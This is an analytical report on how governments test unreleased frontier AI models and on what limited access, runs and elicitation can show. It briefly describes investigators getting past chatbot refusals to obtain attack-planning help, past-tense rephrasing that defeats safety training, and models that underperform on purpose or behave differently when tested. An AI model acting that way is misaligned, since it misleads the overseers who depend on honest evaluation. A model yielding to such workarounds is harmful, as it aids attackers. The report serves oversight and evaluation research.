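# Government Testing of Unreleased AI Models: What Limited Access, Time and Effort Allow It to Measure

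## What a pre-release government review is

A pre-release review is a test that a government body runs or commissions on an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer makes the model generally available. Two bodies do most of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, has tested models since November 2023. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, tells agencies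 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This report uses the name CAISI for all three periods.

The reviewers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, and on a few dangers. One is cyberattacks, because a model that can find an unknown flaw in common software and write the code to exploit it is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Another is help with biological or chemical weapons, where the worry is often that an untrained person could use a model to get past the steps that would otherwise stop them. UK AISI also tests for loss of control, in which systems carry out long sequences of actions on their own in ways that might limit human oversight.

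Developers already test their own models for much the same things, so a government review has to offer something more. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* puts independence first. A company selling a model also chooses which of its risks to examine, and a tester with no stake in the sale can check that choice as well as the results. Governments also have information they can't share. To judge whether a model would help a particular kind of attacker, testers need details about how the harm could be done and who might do it, and much of that is highly sensitive. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants to make reviews compulsory, argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government.

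A review also gives officials notice of what is coming, even when nobody can act on the model itself. This is a more modest reason for a review, but it may be the strongest. UK AISI lists it among the benefits of independent testing, along with checking companies' claims, helping developers make their systems safer and advancing the science of evaluation. The institute calls a review a snapshot and does not offer a seal of approval, as it considers the science "too nascent" for anyone to certify a system as safe.

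### Three questions about one model

A model's capabilities determine whether it can break into a hospital's computers. Its tendencies determine whether it would do so unprompted, for example because a break-in was the shortest way to finish a harmless task. Its safeguards determine whether it refuses a stranger who asks for the break-in, even when he tries to talk it round. A capable, well-behaved model may have flimsy safeguards, and a badly behaved model may be incapable of the break-in, which makes its behaviour of little concern for now.

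A real test usually measures one of these more than the others. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots already on the market: Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators encountered refusals, deleted answers and account suspensions on all four, but got around them and obtained usable help with planning an attack from each in under twelve hours. This result concerns the chatbots' safeguards and doesn't measure the most that any of them could do. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the chatbots.

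DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, bears on all three questions. Its 600 items cover matters such as synthesis and molecular design, where the same process might yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time, which is a capability result. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as possibly dangerous. That result concerns tendencies and safeguards, and a model that was better at chemistry could have done the same.

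This report focuses on capability. It discusses a model's tendencies and safeguards only where they distort capability measurements, because a refusal looks the same as an inability in test scores, and a model that holds back during a test looks weaker than it is.

### The working vocabulary

A model's capability is what a stated kind of user can get it to do with stated tools and a stated budget. Without these details, a claim such as "the model can hack a company" is too vague to test. A test could confirm or refute the claim that a professional who gives the model a command line and a day of running time gets into a specified network in half of the attempts.

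Elicitation is the effort to draw out the capability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A tester who asks a model to find the flaw in a program may get a vague reply. If she puts more effort into the prompt, telling the same model to list every place where the program accepts outside input and check them one at a time, it may find the flaw.

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. To act, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that supplies tools, a memory and a loop. A very simple scaffold runs the model's command on a real computer, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for the next command. Each turn of the loop uses tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. An English token is roughly three quarters of a word. The token budget is the amount of text that testers allow for one attempt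 before they stop it. If a model uses 90,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget to read log files, it has little left for the attack, and testers may record the attempt as a failure.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. A developer might give testers the checkpoint from 1 March, keep training the model, and release the checkpoint from 20 March. The testers would then have tested a slightly different model from the one the public gets.

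Safeguards are the measures that keep a released model from giving dangerous help. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, its training should lead it to decline. If it starts to answer anyway, a filter can cut the text off, and a monitor can flag the account to the company's staff. Because these safeguards interfere with measuring capability, reviewers often want a reduced-safeguard model, in which the developer has weakened or removed the refusals and filters. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply CAISI with such versions.

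### One review from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in the autumn, and its staff have noticed that the model is unusually good at finding software flaws.

The review starts with an agreement, since without one the reviewers have nothing to test. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, all of which can take place on classified premises. They also allow specialists from across the government to take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The developer then gives the reviewers access to the model, on terms that determine much of the rest of the review.

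Next, the reviewers choose their tests. UK AISI tries to start from a path to harm and work back to the skills it requires. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read as if a beginner wrote them, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded sessions with real beginners. The tests also need broad coverage, because UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another. A poor score in one area therefore does not show that the model is weak in the others. Reviewers cannot test some things directly, such as large-scale harm, so they need a harmless proxy and an argument that the proxy is a fair one.

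The tests vary in how much time and effort they take. Automated question sets take the least. A second model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts, and UK AISI checks its grades against scores from human experts. Agent tasks put the model in a scaffold and have it carry out a task. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, where the model has to find a piece of text that the testers have hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score. In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model directly, either following the fixed steps of a scenario or starting from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and seeing how far it gets. This tests the model in depth but over a narrow range, and the specialists usually try each scenario only once. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people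 who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

UK AISI described a system of tiers for rationing its testing effort. Light automated tests come first, and a worrying or surprising result leads to manual testing, then full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. UK AISI called the tiers a work in progress and left open how well the light tests predict the results of the heavier ones. This matters because if the light tests miss an ability, testers never run the heavier tests that might have found it, and the review ends early with no worrying result.

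In the invented case, the reviewers run the model on a few dozen target systems, with several attempts on each. They tune their prompts and scaffold on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would inflate the score. They also need something to compare the score with. UK AISI uses human beginners, human experts or other leading models, depending on the danger in question. A score of 40% means little to a minister unless she also knows that last year's best model got 10%, or that professionals get 90%.

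Somebody then reads transcripts, which are full records of each attempt, including what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. If the model failed on twelve targets, the transcripts may show that it never found a way into nine of them, that the target machine had crashed on two, and that it found the flag on one but reported it in the wrong format. Only the first nine failures are evidence against the model's ability, but the score counts all twelve the same way.

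The reviewers report privately to the developer. In the invented case, the company might then strengthen its filter for hacking requests, give defenders the model some weeks before everyone else, or change nothing. A public report may follow, though in the United States neither the government nor the company has to publish one.

### From the first institutes to the agreements of May 2026

The British and American institutes both date from 2023. The American one originated in an executive order of the Biden administration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It announced its first two agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The two institutes also signed a memorandum of understanding and started to arrange joint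 tests.

American testing continued after the change of president in 2025. Axios had reported that the institute would probably turn from safety towards speeding AI up, and its new name, CAISI, dropped the word "safety". But on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that those with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing".

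### The order of 2 June 2026 and the August framework

By then the White House was working on something more formal. President Trump called off a first signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Section 3 of the order, which covers new models, concerns only cyber capabilities. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models exceed the threshold. NIST, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role, but the order does not specify how CAISI's own reviews fit in with the new process.

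The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, which is a short time for testing. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already done something similar in April 2026, when it announced that selected partners would get its model Mythos before everyone else so that they could harden their systems.

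The Federal Register places the 30-day period before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners". News reports tend to describe it more broadly as a period before release. A public launch could follow the partner release immediately or weeks later.

The agencies more or less met the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, described its contents as tests of hacking ability. The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details either.

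The order outlines the American system publicly, but the text containing the working rules has not been released. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's index of those records, lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

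### What a review can block

Under the order, a developer may decline a pre-release review, or may take part, get an alarming result and still release the model immediately. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. CAISI's own agreements aim at what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", and UK AISI also tests by arrangement with the companies.

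In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray was less sure that the word "voluntary" settles the matter. It accepted that the order is voluntary in form but pointed to how much the order sets up, including classified benchmarks at the NSA and a government-managed review window. A company may decline a review, but whether it would in practice refuse an administration that had built all this is a separate question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

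Another complaint concerns the director of the NSA, who helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside party with the technical knowledge is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, though cleared officials would still make the final decision. The objection seems right about the text of the order. The unpublished framework might contain such a check, but outsiders can't tell.

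Section 3(c) limits what officials can set up under the order, but it does not bind Congress. On 10 November 2026, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes, for 30 days with a possible 30 more. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. The bill went to two House committees. Until it or a similar bill becomes law, the American system depends on developers' consent.

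In early December 2026 that system was unsettled. The order was still in force and the framework was in use, but the president had announced a new body on 4 October, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that CAISI had no permanent director in November and that its staff had recently begun to report informally to a White House office. It gives CAISI's annual budget as $10 million, well below UK AISI's. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' stories, so these details need some caution.

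People sometimes confuse the review framework with a White House accord that six companies have signed on their internal controls. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for a first review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will work for the companies, and the accord's milestones do not include giving government testers an unreleased model.

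## What a success or a failure in testing shows

Reviewers learn more from a success than from a failure. If a model breaks into a test network once in ten attempts, they know that it can do so with those tools and that token budget. If it fails all ten times, it may lack the skill, but it may also have been unlucky, run out of tokens one step from the end, or needed output that the scaffold cut off.

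In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their case on the view that a success in testing conclusively establishes a capability, while a failure is only weak evidence that the capability is missing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains this difference by distinguishing competence from performance. It cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Testers see only the system's performance, which can be poor even when the system is competent.

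A success is invalid if, for example, the model saw the answer in its training data or found the flag in a file that the testers left readable by mistake. Reviewers can usually tell whether a success is valid by reading the transcript and running the task again. A failure is harder to check because reviewers can't list every possible explanation for it. Even a valid success doesn't show that the model is reliable. If a model succeeds in one of ten independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

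### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is a subtraction:

elicitation gap = best score that a stated actor could obtain − score that the testers obtained

Suppose the testers get a model to solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and a criminal group with six months and a million dollars could get it to solve 65%. The gap for that group is 25 percentage points. A teenager with a free weekend and an ordinary subscription might get it to solve only 20%, so the gap for him is minus 20 points and the test overstates the danger.

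The formula needs a named actor because "best obtainable" has no upper limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a model's performance on a task can always be improved further. With enough data and computing power, someone could train almost any large model to do almost anything, but the result would then be little evidence about the original model. The paper therefore ties elicitation to the effort that "a motivated bad actor would carry out". It says that how much effort a dangerous-capability test deserves is still an open question.

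Nobody can observe the attacker's best score directly. Reviewers can raise their own score until further work barely improves it, then judge whether the attacker would score higher. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, which has more money and expertise, and whose abilities are mostly secret. Government reviewers are better placed than a company to make this judgement. They may also have advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a model with reduced safeguards or the ability to fine-tune it. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

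The gap between what testers get a model to do and what it can do can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which a new scaffold raised the share of one class of software flaw that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit from 5% to 71%. In an account of its early work, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

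A published score is hard to interpret if the testers don't describe their methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without such a description is really a claim about a testing configuration. Testers also need to explain why they chose those methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy 50% on whether it justified its elicitation as a match for potential attackers. The policy named prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but it didn't connect them to anything an attacker was likely to do.

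### What a few runs can rule out

Chance is the easiest source of failure to deal with, because there is a formula for it. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent run, it fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could plausibly be after n failures, set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Three failures with no successes give an upper bound of 63% on the true success rate, and ten give 26%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a run of failures this long would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

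The table shows the bound next to the chance that testing completely misses an ability that works 30% of the time, and the same chance for one that works 5% of the time.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a 30% ability | Chance of missing a 5% ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 34% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.1% | 36% |
| 60 | 5% | almost none | 5% |

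Ten runs are therefore enough to catch an ability that works fairly often, but they will usually miss one that works 5% of the time. An attacker may be able to keep trying, however. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 64% for p = 5% and k = 20. How much this matters depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in software on his own computer can fail nineteen times with little consequence, but nineteen failed attempts to break into a bank would probably set off an alarm.

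The formulas assume independent runs, which testers can easily overcount. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the security company APIsec, considers an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply. The whole session is one trial, because the expert may have used all hundred prompts on the same wrong idea. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed. UK AISI's red-teamers usually try each scenario only once, and for n = 1 the upper bound is 95%, so on the statistics alone a single failed session rules out almost nothing.

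Automated question sets have a milder form of the same problem. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that fails one tends to fail the others. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a set provides about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

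More runs reduce the role of chance, but they don't help with poor elicitation, because it affects every run alike. For example, a scaffold might cut off each command's output after 500 characters when the model needs to read a log file of 5,000. The model would then fail every time. After 10,000 failures, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate, which is correct for the model in that scaffold. But the 10,000 runs place no limit on the success rate of an attacker who writes a better scaffold.

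Kaur points out that a measured rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling method as well as the model, so changing the procedure can change the rate even when the model stays the same. How much a failure counts as evidence therefore depends on how likely the procedure was to succeed if the model had the ability. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would report success on 90% of capable models and, through false alarms, on 10% of incapable ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with an incapable model as with a capable one, so a single failed campaign is substantial evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the campaign would succeed on only 20% of capable models, with the same false alarm rate, the ratio drops to about 1.1 and a failure is close to worthless as evidence.

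Kaur recommends that testers estimate the first of these numbers with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and counting how often the ability appears. In the example of the faulty scaffold, the known-capable model would fail too, so the testers would look for the fault. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate. The rate may not carry over to the new model, which may need different prompts or behave differently when it recognises a test. Still, a positive control is one of the few methods that take little effort and help testers tell whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because the test was poor.

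### From "no dangerous result" to "below the threshold"

Officials and developers don't usually want to know only that a set of attempts failed. They want to conclude that the model lies below some threshold of danger. The literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, calls this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out its standard structure, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work it out in detail for hacking. Several of the writers of the template worked at UK AISI. Adapted to a government review, the argument needs six premises:

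1. The reviewers have identified the ways in which the feared attacker could use the model to do serious harm.
2. A model that fails the chosen test tasks could not help him in any of those ways.
3. The threshold score is no higher than the score at which the help becomes dangerous.
4. The model scored below the threshold, and neither chance nor faulty equipment explains the low score.
5. The testers drew out at least as much of the model's ability as the attacker could.
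6. All of this will remain true for as long as the conclusion is in use.

**Identifying the harms.** Goemans and colleagues describe each danger by its attacker, method and target. In their main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They suggest starting with the easiest such cases, reasoning that a model too weak for these is unlikely to enable anything worse. This assumes that models find the same things easy as people do, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged", with systems excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. A model could fail the apprentice's exercises and still be good at some step that normally needs an expert. Goemans and colleagues also accept that nobody can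 list wholly new kinds of attack in advance. For those, their template relies on monitoring after release, and they note that harm could occur before monitoring detects it.

Someone has to show that a model's failure on a set of capture-the-flag challenges predicts its failure against a real power station. Experts can give an opinion, and experiments can check whether people who do well on one also do well on the other. Goemans and colleagues note that separate scores for finding flaws and exploiting them may not show what a model can do when it combines the two. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks on which the model does badly. Government reviewers have less reason to do this.

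To set the threshold, reviewers need to know how well a non-expert and an apprentice would do on the same tasks with only the internet for help. This requires experiments with people, and a paid volunteer may not try as hard as a criminal. UK AISI has said that it aims to define in advance which results count as above a threshold. That guards against changing the threshold after seeing the results, but it can't show that the threshold was set at the right level.

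**Trusting the score.** A competent team can do more to secure this premise than any of the other five. It can run enough attempts, read the transcripts and have someone else check the logs. Three runs per task would not be enough for most purposes.

The hardest premise to support is that testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could. Goemans and colleagues adjust the standard to the threat, so testing whether a model helps beginners requires less elicitation than testing whether it helps states. For the most demanding tests, they say testers should keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no more failures from avoidable causes and further effort brings little. This is a sensible rule for when to stop, but meeting it shows only that these testers have run out of productive ideas, and another team may have better ones. Fine-tuning gives some protection against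 underestimating a model, including one that underperforms on purpose, but testers need good examples to train on. They may not have access to the software flaws a state has collected privately, and no examples exist for methods that no human has discovered.

A test result may not stay accurate, because the developer may change the model afterwards and outsiders may find better ways to use it. The reviewers can reduce this problem by testing again, if they still have access. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the model when a later test goes badly.

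The conclusion depends on all six premises being true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. These figures are invented, and the premises in a real review would not be independent, but the example shows that a conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise is probably true. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities as future work.

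The argument still works for weak models and modest attackers, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually have to argue from safeguards instead. This happened quickly in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

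### Whether a lower bound is any use

A test that can show only that a model is at least this capable seems useless for what officials care about most, which is ruling out danger. Barnett and Thiergart make this objection, arguing that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on capability and that more thorough testing of the current kind wouldn't change that. Their premise that tests bound capability only from below is no longer controversial. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it "a commonplace", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar point about harm, that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst possible.

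Any failure in testing is compatible with some hidden ability, so a critic who accepts no negative evidence could never call any model safe, even one that can barely write a sentence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that weaknesses in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. If testers make a serious attempt to draw out a dangerous capability and fail, the estimate of danger should fall. Officials still have to decide what to do while that estimate is uncertain.

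One answer is to leave a safety margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating scores as lower bounds and making decisions with conservative margins, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends including tasks at the critical level of difficulty and somewhat below it. If a score of 60% would be dangerous, officials might act at 40%. This works if the relevant attacker can raise the model's score by less than 20 points over what the testers achieved. If the attacker can raise it by 30, a model that scores 35% in the review, too low to prompt action, could reach 65% in the attacker's hands.

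The size of the margin therefore depends on how much extra effort would raise the model's scores, which nobody can observe. Testers can estimate this from the gains that extra effort produced in earlier models, but a new technique may raise scores more than any previous one did. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs will always come first. A dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the milder ability meant to serve as a warning, or develop between two scheduled tests. A wide margin helps with some of this, but it also restricts models that would have done no harm.

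Another answer is to compare the new model with older ones under identical conditions, which avoids having to know the highest score each could reach. Suppose a model that has been public for a year scores 30%, and the new one scores 31% with the same tasks, scaffold and budget. Poor elicitation probably lowered both scores. If it lowered them by about the same amount, the new model adds little to the existing danger. But the amounts may differ, because a new model may gain far more from good tools than its predecessor did. UK AISI has raised the related question of how much effort to spend tailoring the elicitation to each model when time is short. Identical prompts may favour the model the testers wrote them for.

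Comparing models also takes a lot of data when the events are rare. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of harmful answers of 1% and 0.5%. To show that one model's rate is below 1%, they would need 299 prompts with no harmful answers. A short review can therefore detect a large difference in ability between two models, but often not a small one.

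Many decisions don't require an upper bound on a model's abilities. Based on a single valid success, a company can strengthen its filters, officials can warn the owners of vulnerable software, and reviewers can start a more intensive test. A review that leads to any of these is useful even if it missed other abilities. This supports using tests to find dangers, but gives much less support to using them to clear a model for release. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because a developer who hears of no alarming result will normally go ahead as planned, whether or not the reviewers meant to clear the model.

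### The gap between tests and real use

Even a valid success in a test may not predict what happens in real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". It concerns whether the task or setting was the right one, whereas the elicitation gap concerns how much of its ability a model displays on a given task. Their report, published in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts, covers evidence published before December 2025.

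Some tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, a model may reach the right answer through a shortcut in the wording, without having the knowledge being tested. It may also have seen the questions in training, which Bengio and colleagues say most developers neither track nor disclose. Both faults inflate the score, so a high score on a biology test may reflect memorized answers, in which case it would not show reviewers that the model knows the biology.

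Other tests measure a real skill that is less useful outside the laboratory. The report describes an AI agent that wrote working code, but people still had to spend considerable effort repairing it before they could use it in a real project. In another study, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it had slowed them down by 19%. Similarly, a security test would exaggerate the threat from a model that could capture flags on a tidy practice network but couldn't find its way around a messy real one.

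Tests can also miss a model's faults. When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions, so the benchmarks didn't reveal the problem. Testers also can't foresee every way people will use a model. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

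The evaluation gap does not justify adjusting every score in the same direction. For each test, a reviewer has to judge whether it is easier or harder than the real task, and for whom. On negative results, Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because performance depends so heavily on the examples and prompts. They also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

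## Whether, when and for how long reviewers get the model

A British or American review can start only when the developer agrees to hand over the model. In September 2026 it became clear that the British reviewers might also need the US government's agreement.

### The White House request of September 2026

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had, for the first time, released the latest version of its Mythos model without giving it to UK AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that month that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

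On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. He also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

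The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, while Business Standard called it a change. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes de Zoete's letter, which pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Both accounts could be right if the Americans had tested Astra first.

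It is also unclear whether the request explains why Mythos 5.1 was kept from UK AISI. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request, but Bloomberg reported that the company had given no explanation. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and a similar restriction could have kept the model from UK AISI without any further request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts a second refusal by Anthropic in September, after the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. Kelly bases this on the Politico report, and neither company had confirmed it when Kelly wrote.

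The request lasted a few weeks at most. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, though the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 1 December UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave results for OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI doesn't offer these versions to the public, so it was evidently cooperating with the institute by then.

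De Zoete played down the loss of one model, arguing that UK AISI's relationships let it test a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". If the leading models improve more or less together, officials can estimate from tests of Astra roughly what Mythos 5.1 can do, which may be enough for a general warning to the owners of computer networks. But they can't learn anything about Mythos 5.1's own safeguards this way. Missing one model can also mean missing a large jump in capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that on UK AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Reviewers who had tested Sol but not Astra would have thought the network could still withstand AI attacks.

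Whether governments test at the same time or one after another also affects how long each gets before release. Suppose the American review takes 30 days and the British one takes 14. The developer waits 30 days if the reviews start together, but 44 if the British review starts when the American one ends. A developer that won't wait the extra 14 days will release the model before the British test it.

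### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has powers that neither UK AISI nor CAISI has. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, including before release. It can also restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

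In late August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety and security, including evaluations by independent outsiders, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, on copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. On 11 October the Commission was still going through replies, according to the Arabic-language Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not in itself establish a breach.

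The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has tested at least two models, starting after launch in both cases. TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*, citing a Commission spokesperson, reports that the agency got GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch and Mythos 5 in September. It says ENISA waited five months for Mythos 5, counting from an announcement in April, but that announcement was probably for the earlier Mythos Preview. The article treats the tests as an early use of the new powers, but it doesn't describe a formal Article 92 evaluation, and the companies may have handed over the models voluntarily.

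The Commission can use its legal power to overcome a refusal, but it still needs people who can do the tests. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. The legal power could also create a conflict for American companies. The White House has already asked for a model to be kept from the British government. If it asked a company to keep one from the Commission, the company would have to refuse one of the two, and the Commission could fine it under the AI Act.

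### How long the windows are

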